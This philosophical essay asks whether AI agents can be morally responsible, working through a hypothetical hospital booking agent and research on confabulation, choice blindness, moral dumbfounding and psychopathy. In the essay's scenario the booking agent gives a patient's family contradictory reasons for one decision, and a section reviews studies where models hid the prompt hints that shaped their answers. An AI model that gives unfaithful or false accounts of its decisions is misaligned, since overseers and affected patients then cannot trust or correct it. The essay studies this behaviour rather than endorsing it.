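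Young children show that being able to produce a reason isn't enough either. A four-year-old who hits her brother can often explain that she did it because he took her truck. Her parents ask partly to teach her that some answers are better than others, and they don't hold her to her reply as they would an adult. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most philosophers don't expect AI agents to justify what they do, because such agents have no real goals. She suggests that their moral status might resemble that of infants, who have intentions but are not moral agents. But unlike an infant, who plainly wants things and can't talk about them, a language model can produce any number of reasons and may not want anything.

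Smith's requirement that the agent be open to demands for justification still stands. Being open to such a demand must mean more than that someone can ask "why?", since a person can ask that of a storm. Huck, the nurse and the woman who had the stroke can all understand an objection as being about something they did, and can change course or make amends if they come to see that it is sound. This takes more than reasons-responsiveness in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because a scheduler might respond to every medical reason in its files and still have no way to process a complaint about a decision it has already made.

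On this version, the classifier is exempt because nothing the woman says to it can change whatever led it to postpone her, not because it cannot write sentences. Engineers could use her complaint to retrain it, but then they would be weighing what she said, not the classifier. The language model can at least take in her objection and connect it with the decision. If the objection could also change what the booking agent does, the agent would meet much of the requirement, though a functionalist and a defender of the mind-based account would disagree about whether it had really taken anything in.

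### Answers without memory

Suppose the woman asks the booking agent on Monday why it postponed her, and the model replies that the other patient's case was more urgent. On Tuesday her daughter asks the same question in a new conversation. The model has no record of Monday's exchange and replies that urgency played no part, because the hospital schedules patients strictly by date of referral. Both replies are fluent, and either might be a reasonable justification if it were true.

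A surgeon who forgets what she told a patient is still bound by it, and the patient can remind her. Brandom's theory allows for this because it makes a person's commitments depend partly on what others are entitled to hold her to, and not only on what she remembers. The woman's daughter could also remind the model, by copying Monday's reply into Tuesday's conversation. If the model then withdraws one of the explanations, and later bookings follow the one it keeps, the written record serves much of the purpose that memory serves for the surgeon. But if the family has to paste in the same text again on Wednesday, and the bookings carry on as before, they can't hold the booking agent to anything.

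The contradiction is a more serious problem than the forgetting. People are allowed to change their minds, but that means giving up what they thought before. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, notices that this has produced a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. The patients it has treated may then look balanced overall, but Babic and colleagues think the hospital should at least be open about the switch and the reason for it, which might itself need justifying. The booking agent, rather than switching policies, has given incompatible accounts of a single past decision. At least one of them is false, and it has withdrawn neither.

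The run of the model that answers the woman's questions may not be the one that postponed her overnight, and it may have only a log to go on. It would then be more like a press officer than a surgeon. A press officer can answer for a hospital only because the hospital has authorised her to speak and will stand by what she says. Similarly, the reply counts as the booking agent's own answer only if it constrains the agent's later decisions. Otherwise it is at most the hospital's answer, and only if the hospital stands by it.

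The model in these two conversations has therefore given the family some claims to check, but it has not answered for the postponement. The lasting record that would help a booking agent keep its promises would also help here, provided that the record constrained later bookings. If the agent tried to move the woman again, she could quote Monday's reply, and the agent would have to keep her slot, point to a relevant difference or admit that it had been wrong.

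## Whether the reasons people and machines give are their real reasons

The booking agent gave the woman and her daughter incompatible reasons for the same postponement. A surgeon who postpones a patient could lie about why, but she could also be sincerely wrong about it. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons, and they call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that did not produce the judgment or act. The corresponding question for a model is whether its explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output.

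### People's reports of their own reasons

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

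In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning a related pair doubled how often students gave the expected answer (Tide, for "ocean" and "moon"), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

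Some of the students may have been right about why they named Tide. If 20 in every 100 students named Tide after learning the pair, about 10 would probably have named it anyway, and for those 10 the mother's detergent could be the real reason. So the experiment shows that students as a group overlooked an influence, but not which students did.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people work out what probably caused a judgment from general ideas about what causes what, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the process behind it. A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier supports this. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically thought of turning it into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed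 them. One psychology professor credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them said the useless one had helped.

If this explanation is right, people will usually be correct when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the response. This matters for responsibility because moral reasons are often like that. A scheduler who moves a patient because somebody else is bleeding to death probably knows why he did it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

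Still, some of the mistakes concern serious matters. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the subjects kept insisting that they had not.

### Moral judgments without reasons

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues thought that moral judgment in general works like this. In their best-known story, adult siblings Julie and Mark have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, and neither comes to any harm. Most people say at once that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will be hurt, although the story rules this out. Eventually many say they can't explain why it was wrong but just know it was.

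Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, reported interviews in which an experimenter argued against each reason people gave. According to Stanley et al. (2019), 20% of participants thought at the start that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and 32% did at the end. The arguments therefore changed some minds, but most people kept their judgment after losing their reasons for it. Haidt and Björklund later said that giving people a distracting task left them short of reasons more often but did not change their judgments, as one would expect if the reasons had not been producing the judgments.

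The evidence for moral dumbfounding is thin for such an influential idea. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), points out that direct evidence for it had been limited to a single study. Royzman, Kim and Leeman also argue, in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), that many of the people in these interviews had reasons that the experimenter refused to count. Some did not believe the siblings could be sure of avoiding harm, whatever the story said. Others thought incest was wrong in itself. When Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone with a reason of either kind, 14 people remained. Only three of them disapproved of what the siblings did, and only one kept disapproving without offering any reason.

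This shows that dumbfounding is much rarer than the original interviews suggested, but not that the reasons people had produced their judgments. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone asked whether the risk of harm mattered to her will tend to say yes, because harm is a plausible reason to disapprove of something.

Dumbfounding also differs from confabulation in that a person who says "I can't explain it" has stopped offering reasons that don't work. She is in much the same position as the nurse who can't say why a patient looks ill, and she may be more honest than someone with a fluent answer.

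### Defending an opinion that one did not give

Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when someone secretly switches what they chose. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other face, then asked why they had preferred it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people in this version missed 87% of the switches when they happened, and that 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the face they had not chosen had.

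Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles. The rest rated statements about current issues, for example whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime. A paper slip containing some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard and revealed reversed versions underneath. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the person's rating was unchanged. The experimenters asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of them to reversed statements.

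Of all the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters, who did not know what anyone had originally answered, judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. These were not all lukewarm opinions. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. (The published detection rates don't quite add up, with 41.3% and 4.4% giving a total of 47.2%, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

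The reasons these people gave for the reversed opinion can't have led them to their original rating. But a person may honestly see merit in both sides of the surveillance debate, and may reasonably trust what looks like her own answer on the form. So the experiment is better evidence that people can sincerely argue for a view they never expressed than that they have no moral views.

This finding is also a problem for Haidt's theory. If a strong feeling produces each moral judgment, then arguing for the opposite judgment should have felt wrong, and more people should have noticed the switch. Hall and colleagues make this point and suggest that argument may play a larger part in moral judgment than theories based on feeling allow.

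### Whether models' explanations are faithful

Suppose the booking agent nearly always keeps the woman's slot. But when someone adds a note to her file saying that the theatre manager would like the other patient to go first, the agent nearly always postpones her and explains that the other patient's case was more urgent. We can then be fairly sure that the note made the difference, though the explanation doesn't mention it.

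Miles Turpin and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models' step-by-step explanations could leave out the feature of the prompt that had swayed their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, by planting hints about the answer in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. The survey compares these models to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects. The design is much the same, since in both cases researchers change something, see whether the answers change, and check whether the explanations mention it.

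An explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. The model might have looked for reasons to support the hinted answer and found a good one, which then also helped to produce the answer.

A study that Anthropic published in 2025 found that one of its models did arithmetic differently from how it said it did. When the model added two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that description from people's written explanations, but had developed its own way of adding during training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts that models can misdescribe how they calculate, and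 says that some of their apparent introspection is undoubtedly confabulation.

There is a general reason to expect such errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate information about how the answer came about. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the answer. So if the hospital requires the booking agent to explain every decision, the agent may make different decisions than it otherwise would have.

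But the explanations can help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behavior with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to a question about it would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among commercial models, so whether larger models explain themselves better may depend on the measure used.

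Neither result shows that a model has special knowledge of itself. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the passages people marked as important. Perhaps these models are just better at working out which parts of a text would matter to any competent reader. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's accurate reports arise in the same way, from a general theory that happens to be right.

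### Whether models have special access to themselves

To find out whether a model does more than this, researchers look for *privileged access*, information about its own workings that nobody could reliably get from its behaviour alone. The results conflict. In one experiment, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models are no better at working out their own sampling temperature than another model's.

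Another method, concept injection, interferes with the network directly. Researchers add a pattern of activity that stands for some concept and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. A correct answer is better evidence than a good prediction, provided the model gives it before writing anything from which it could infer the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes this a condition of introspection. Some results have been positive, but models' reports about themselves have been unreliable in other tests. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording a situation could change what models reported about their own states even when those states stayed the same.

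*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even some of the positive results have a mundane explanation: a model trained to describe its own internal activity does better than another model would because that activity is already in the form it works with, while the other model would have to translate it. This is a good reason not to call the result introspection in the psychologist's sense. But for the woman who wants to know why she lost her slot, whether the report is accurate matters much more than how the model arrived at it.

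### Moral language and moral choices

Few of these experiments involve moral decisions. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied the reasons that models give in moral dilemmas, using Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of how moral reasoning develops. Kohlberg sorted people into six stages by their reasons rather than their verdicts. In his most famous dilemma, Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. The table gives an invented example of a reason at each stage, the share of model responses that Kasat and colleagues report at that stage, and their approximate figure for people.

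| Stage | What the reason appeals to | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | He would go to prison | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | He needs his wife at home | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good husband would do it | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | Nobody could run a shop if theft were allowed | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and the purpose of laws | Property law exists to serve people, and she has a right to live | 55% | about 15% |
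| 6 | Universal principles | Any human life matters more than property | 31% | about 5% |

Kasat and colleagues gave six dilemmas to 13 models. They presented each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Of more than 600 responses, 86% were at stages 5 and 6. The type of prompt made no significant difference, and the average stage for the trolley problem was only a third of a stage higher than for a dilemma about stolen food. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training has taught models to talk like people with mature moral judgment without giving them that judgment.

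The stage scores don't support this very well. An ethics lecturer would probably also give stage 5 and 6 reasons in all six dilemmas, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't reasoning. A model trained on such people's writing would sound like them whether or not it reasoned. As a partial check, Kasat and colleagues point to a model trained mainly for programming, which presumably had less moral training, and say it scored lower. But in their table, its average stage of 5.33 is higher than the averages of six of the other twelve models.

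A mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence that the stated reasons are not the real ones. Kasat and colleagues report that some models, mostly mid-sized ones, gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage, which they call "moral decoupling". Across all the models, though, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). It is also unclear how the researchers decided which choices were low-stage, because their charts treat breaking the rule as the principled option. A model could coherently give a stage 5 reason for following a rule, such as that a doctor should tell a patient the truth because the patient has a right to decide about her own life.

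The measurements have other weaknesses. Three language models judged the stages, and they may rate talk of rights and dignity too highly. The human percentages are rough. The paper also gives inconsistent ranges for how far the models' answers diverge from people's. The models fall between about 0.20 and 0.76 in one caption, but all of them are above 0.60 in another. The finding that models mostly use the language of principles and rights probably still holds, because it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

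Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found much more variety when they looked at which ethical theory was most prominent in each step of a model's reasoning. In three models, the most prominent theory changed in 55 to 58% of moves from one step to the next. For example, a model might begin with a duty and then turn to consequences. This is compatible with Kasat and colleagues' result, because a duty and a calculation of welfare can both count as high-stage reasons. Switching theories is not a fault in itself, since most difficult decisions involve more than one kind of consideration. In a related experiment, making models stick to a single theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. But when a model cites a different principle at each step, it is hard to tell which one the decision was based on.

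### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models' stated reasons with people's, using 500 short moral cases from an existing benchmark. Seven models judged each case, as did three people from a pool of five. In most kinds of case, the models and the people also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

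The three leading commercial models matched the majority human verdict in 88.3 to 88.9% of cases, but they matched people's reasons much less closely. Where judges could choose more than one reason, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number that either selected. If one judge chose harm and respect and the other chose only harm, the overlap would be 0.5. The average overlap between people and models was 0.350 in cases of everyday wrongdoing and 0.235 in cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty.

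The paper's title makes the gap between people and models sound more alarming than it is, because people didn't agree with each other much either. The average overlap between two people's reasons was 0.420 in the first kind of case and 0.265 in the second, only slightly higher than the overlap between a person's and a model's. The leading models agreed with one another far more, at 0.687 and 0.478.

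Still, models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one case, someone asks a driver whether he isn't supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has nothing to do with paying the toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" and models most often chose "morally wrong". Models also cited promises, the principle people cited most in those cases, much less often than people did.

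Machidon and colleagues say that they compared stated reasons, not the causes of the verdicts. Their human participants all came from a similar Central European background, so another group might have given other reasons. The risk with the booking agent is that it could agree with the staff about nearly every patient for a year and then disagree about a patient to whom the hospital had made a promise.

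### The parity argument

The case for exempting machines from responsibility depends on the premise that a responsible agent can give others its real reasons for acting. The parity argument is that if people often can't do this either, unfaithful explanations can't exempt machines alone. Either the stocking buyers, the bystanders and the people in the park are also exempt, or responsibility doesn't require being able to give one's real reasons.

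The argument succeeds against a strict version of the requirement. Nobody thinks that a bystander who walks past someone having a seizure is excused because he is wrong about why he didn't stop. But the argument can't show that any machine is responsible. Someone who forgot her glasses and someone who is blind may both fail an eyesight test, even though they don't see equally well. So anyone who wants to exempt only machines from responsibility has to explain how machines' failures differ from ours.

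One reply is that people can be corrected. Suppose a surgeon says she postpones patients only when the delay is safe, and a colleague shows her that she postpones patients with foreign accents twice as often as others with the same condition. She may be appalled and start checking her decisions. But people resist this sort of correction more than the reply assumes, as Latané and Darley's subjects did. A model may accept the correction at once, but this is weak evidence because models also give way to users who merely insist. The correction matters only if it lasts, so the reply distinguishes people from systems that lose it when the conversation ends, but not from a booking agent with a record that governs its later decisions.

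It seems more promising to say that people can make a reason their own after they have acted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice-blindness experiments may come to prefer the option that the experimenter secretly gave them. A reason that began as a confabulation can influence what they do later. A justification also commits the person who gives it, even if their introspection is inaccurate. If the surgeon says that she postponed a patient because the risk was low, her colleagues can hold her to that, whatever she was really thinking.

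But adopting a reason after acting doesn't make it the reason one acted. If the surgeon really postponed the patient because of her accent, no later commitment can answer the patient's complaint. The reply also gives no grounds for excluding a booking agent whose stated reasons constrain its later bookings. A defender of the mind-based account will say that the agent wouldn't really own the reason, but that objection is about minds and would apply even if all the agent's explanations were faithful.

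Nobody knows whether models get their reasons wrong more often than people do, though some might argue that they do. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would get their reasons wrong, and the researchers who plant hints are looking for such failures in models. Any difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the situations chosen. A fair comparison would give people and models the same moral cases and the same hidden influences, and ask both for their reasons in the same way.

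People and machines are more likely to differ in what causes their errors. People tend to miss influences that are hard to notice or that seem too silly to matter, such as the position of a pair of stockings. By contrast, a hint about the right answer is there in the text and is an obvious thing to rely on. If a model uses the hint but explains its answer some other way, Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't account for this very well. Perhaps training has rewarded explanations that look like independent reasoning. The model would then be like a student who copies an answer and makes up the working, except that the student knows she is doing it. Confabulation has to be sincere, and it isn't clear that a model's explanation can be either sincere or insincere.

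The difference is real and gives the woman a reason to trust the booking agent's account less than the surgeon's, but it doesn't follow that the agent is exempt from responsibility. We usually blame people more for hiding their reasons. The difference would support an exemption only if it showed that the model has no grasp of the reasons it states, so that its explanations have nothing to do with its decisions. The evidence that explanations help to predict what models do counts against that.

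A machine's reasons are in one respect easier to check than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups, because a shopper can't choose her stockings again with no memory of the first time. The hospital can restore the booking agent to its state that night and give it the woman's file a hundred times, with the other patient's appendix intact. If the agent postpones her as often as it does when the appendix is ruptured, then the rupture was not the reason, even if that explanation sounded sensible.

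## What emotion contributes to moral responsibility

Suppose the booking agent meets every requirement so far. It postpones patients for good medical reasons, the reasons it states are its real ones, and a sound complaint changes how it treats the next patient. The woman might still object that it doesn't care what happened to her. A surgeon whose delay had injured her would probably feel terrible, and the woman may think an agent that can't feel terrible about an injury can't be responsible for it.

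### Three jobs for emotion

An emotion like guilt usually combines a judgment, bodily changes, a tendency to act and a feeling. Because these nearly always occur together in people, we can easily mistake an effect of one of the other parts for an effect of the feeling. Emotion seems to have three functions that matter for responsibility, and we can ask whether each one requires a feeling.

Emotion shows an agent what matters. A human scheduler may read forty files in a morning, one of which mentions that the patient can no longer pick up her baby. Sympathy makes him stop at that line before he has worked out why it is important. Software could do something similar by giving the line more weight than the text around it. A smoke alarm also detects something important without feeling anything, but only the one danger its designers had in mind. The scheduler's sympathy responds to kinds of suffering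 that nobody told him to look for, and a substitute would need a similar range.

Emotion also moves the agent to act. The scheduler could notice the line about the baby and do nothing, but if he feels sorry for the patient, he is more likely to ring her surgeon and ask whether she can wait. An internal state that reliably pushed a system towards helping would have the same effect on the patient, even if the system felt nothing.

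Finally, emotion makes blame affect the person blamed. When the woman tells the surgeon how the delay harmed her, guilt keeps the surgeon thinking about it and makes her want to apologise and be more careful. Software could store the complaint, write an apology and change how it books patients. But on Shoemaker's account, the angry woman also demands that the surgeon appreciate what it was like to be treated that way, and she may not be satisfied until she sees that this hurts the surgeon. An apology from an agent that cannot be hurt might be accurate and useful but still not satisfy her. A substitute for feeling is harder to imagine here than in emotion's other two roles, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer raises a similar difficulty.

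### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can be a moral agent without sentience. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without feeling anything. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures but denies that we can coherently think of them as moral agents. She regards current algorithms as partial moral zombies because they do some of the things that moral agents do.

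Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. It takes a sentiment or passion as well.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
3. Something that feels nothing therefore can't value anything. At most, its "values" are items on a list, with numbers for their importance.
4. Something that doesn't value anything can't act for moral reasons.
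5. So something that feels nothing can't be a moral agent or be morally responsible.

Véliz gives the example of a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She also concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, because only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them properly.

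Véliz describes her view as Humean. David Hume held that reason alone can't move anyone to act, so someone who believes a patient is suffering will do nothing about it unless she also has a passion that the belief engages. But Hume didn't think people always feel their passions much. In the *Treatise* he describes calm passions, such as kindness to children, as "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Many later Humeans go further and define a desire as a state that disposes its owner to bring something about. A machine could have a desire in that sense. So Hume's view supports the claim that moral motivation takes more than belief, but not the claim that an agent has to feel that motivation.

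The third step contrasts valuing something with having it on a list. When people value something, they notice threats to it, give up other things for it and are upset to lose it. A machine might do all of this except be upset. Saying that such a machine has only a list assumes that the feeling is the essential part of valuing. Véliz does suggest one possible use for feeling. A person with a religious upbringing may feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life, whereas an algorithm has no such feeling to help it revise its programming. This is plausible about people, but a signal that a system's current aims were working out badly might help it revise them without being felt.

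#### Her replies to objections

Functionalists would count a machine as a moral agent if it behaved like one in every respect. Véliz doubts that engineers could build such a machine because, like Purves and his co-authors, she thinks nobody can fully codify morality. On her view, a program can therefore only pursue proxies for morality, such as not making people cry, and a robot that pursued that proxy would refuse to vaccinate a child. As before, this argument works better against programs that follow written rules than against trained networks. It also can't count against moral zombies, because they behave exactly as we do by definition.

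Her more important reply is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it concerns the effects of using the label, not whether machines are moral agents. And even if a machine were responsible, its makers could still be responsible too.

Véliz also considers whether a machine might have drives. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve that goal. Véliz replies that "drive" is a misleading word for this, since a machine feels no pull of the kind people feel from hunger or fear. She adds that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. That claim is the one in dispute, so her reply will persuade only people who already accept it.

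Véliz argues against the view that algorithms fall short only because they aren't intelligent enough. A chess program doesn't have the skills to give up chess for charity work, but she replies that if it objected to chess as frivolous, and could act on the objection, it could at least switch itself off in protest. She also cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, a more intelligent machine need not care about anyone. Psychopaths seem to illustrate this, because they can be highly intelligent and have no guilt or sympathy. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so their case can't show that sentience makes the difference. Véliz takes sentience to be necessary but not sufficient, since a being that feels nothing can't feel guilt.

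### People who have never felt pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them injure themselves badly as children because no pain warns them when they burn a hand or break a bone. If step 2 is true as it stands, these people can't understand what it means to hurt someone, so when a man asks a woman with this condition to get off his foot because it hurts, she can't really be responding to his reason.

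Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people with this condition to a control group in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006). The two groups gave similar ratings to verbal descriptions of painful situations and were about equally ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim's face and voice gave no sign of pain, the people with the condition gave lower and more variable ratings and had weaker emotional reactions. Their judgments of other people's pain also depended strongly on their emotional empathy, which was not true of the control group.

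So one's own experience of pain seems to help with the first job, noticing that something matters, when there are few other clues. It doesn't seem necessary for understanding that pain is bad for other people, or for acting on that understanding. The woman can see from the man's face that she is hurting him, and can move because she doesn't want to hurt him. If she didn't move, nobody would accept her not knowing how pain feels as an excuse.

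Véliz says that people needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She could reply that people who can't feel physical pain still know grief, fear and loneliness, and can work out from these what a broken toe might be like. This rescues her argument, but only by weakening step 2 to the claim that an agent must have felt *something* bad. Grief is also not much like a broken toe, so most of what these people know about physical pain must come from what others tell them and from seeing what others do to avoid it. A language model has plenty of people's descriptions of pain, though it may have no bad experience of its own to compare them with.

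The weaker claim is very hard to test on people, because everyone has felt something bad. It may still be true, but neither the example of the foot nor the research on pain gives it much support.

Véliz also suggests that psychopaths may be callous partly because they feel less pain, citing a correlation between their pain tolerance and their callousness. If insensitivity to pain were enough to make someone callous, people born unable to feel pain should be the most callous, but Danziger's results do not suggest that they are.

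### Psychopaths and the moral/conventional task

Psychopaths, whom clinicians diagnose with a standard checklist, usually reason normally and know the rules, but they often break them and show no guilt or remorse afterwards. Studying them is therefore a natural way to learn what moral emotions add to intelligence.

Much of the research uses a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. The experimenter describes a moral transgression, such as hitting another child, or a conventional one, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter then asks whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong somewhere else. Most children distinguish the two kinds by the age of four. They say wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong because it hurts the other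 child.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how James Blair gave a version of the moral/conventional test in 1995 to 10 psychopathic and 10 non-psychopathic offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as other adults do, but the psychopaths answered the same way about moral and conventional transgressions. Neil Levy concluded in 2007 that psychopaths should not be held morally responsible, because to them theft and assault are no more wrong than double-parking. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett reached a similar conclusion.

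Levy's comparison with double-parking doesn't fit the data very well. Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair's psychopaths tended to say that *no* transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. They treated conventional transgressions, such as wearing pyjamas, like moral ones, such as hitting. Blair had expected them to treat moral transgressions like conventional ones, and suggested that they wanted to look reformed, which prisoners hoping for release have an obvious reason to want.

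Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore changed the test by making participants choose which transgressions were moral and which were conventional, so that nobody could appear to do well by condemning them all equally. Among 109 offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

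This study is much larger than Blair's and deals with the most serious problem in his, so it should count for more. However, sorting acts correctly may only require knowing what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their beliefs about society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that such people also judged differently about causing emotional distress, which the standard dilemmas don't isolate. Its participants came from the general population, not prisons.

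Shoemaker cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which children no longer distinguished moral from conventional transgressions when the two seemed equally serious to them. If so, the original test may partly measure how serious people think an act is, rather than whether they grasp a special kind of wrongness.

Even if Blair was right, psychopaths could still be responsible. Heidi Maibom thinks they need only know which acts are prohibited and that others will punish them. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols point out that people blame one another for breaking conventional rules too. Victor Kumar takes a middle position. He thinks Blair's studies show that psychopaths grasp moral concepts incompletely, rather than not at all.

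The evidence that psychopaths' lack of emotion prevents them from *knowing* what is wrong is therefore weak. Their failures seem more obvious in the other two areas, motivation and response to blame. A psychopath who knows that his victim is frightened isn't moved to stop, and later blame doesn't trouble him. But psychopaths are a poor guide to what a machine without feelings would do. The psychopath wants money, status or excitement, and has little to restrain those desires. The booking agent may have no comparable desires. It could also have something the psychopath lacks, an unfelt state that moves it to protect patients as feelings would.

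### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Researchers can also study people who have lost emotional capacities. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is an area low in the front of the brain, near the midline, that people need for normal social emotions. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people who had acquired damage to both sides of this area as adults. Five had severe deficits in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder ones. Their general intelligence was largely intact.

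The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios, 18 of which did not involve morality. A separate group had rated how emotional the proposed acts were, and those in the "personal" scenarios scored about twice as high as those in the "impersonal" ones.

| Moral scenarios | Number | Example | Patients compared with the other groups |
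|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 11 | Diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid having to care for it | All groups refused, with almost no exceptions |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save several people | Patients agreed more often in every scenario |

In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of agreeing to the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other group. For example, if a healthy person agreed 20% of the time, a patient would agree about 54% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only six patients and the comparison with the healthy group had borderline statistical significance.

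Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew explicit rules, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. In the low-conflict cases, the rules gave a clear answer. When the rules conflicted, most people felt a strong aversion to smothering the baby, but the patients presumably didn't. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites evidence for this from skin conductance, a measure of arousal. Healthy people who reacted more strongly to such dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm, and patients with this damage endorsed it without the usual reaction.

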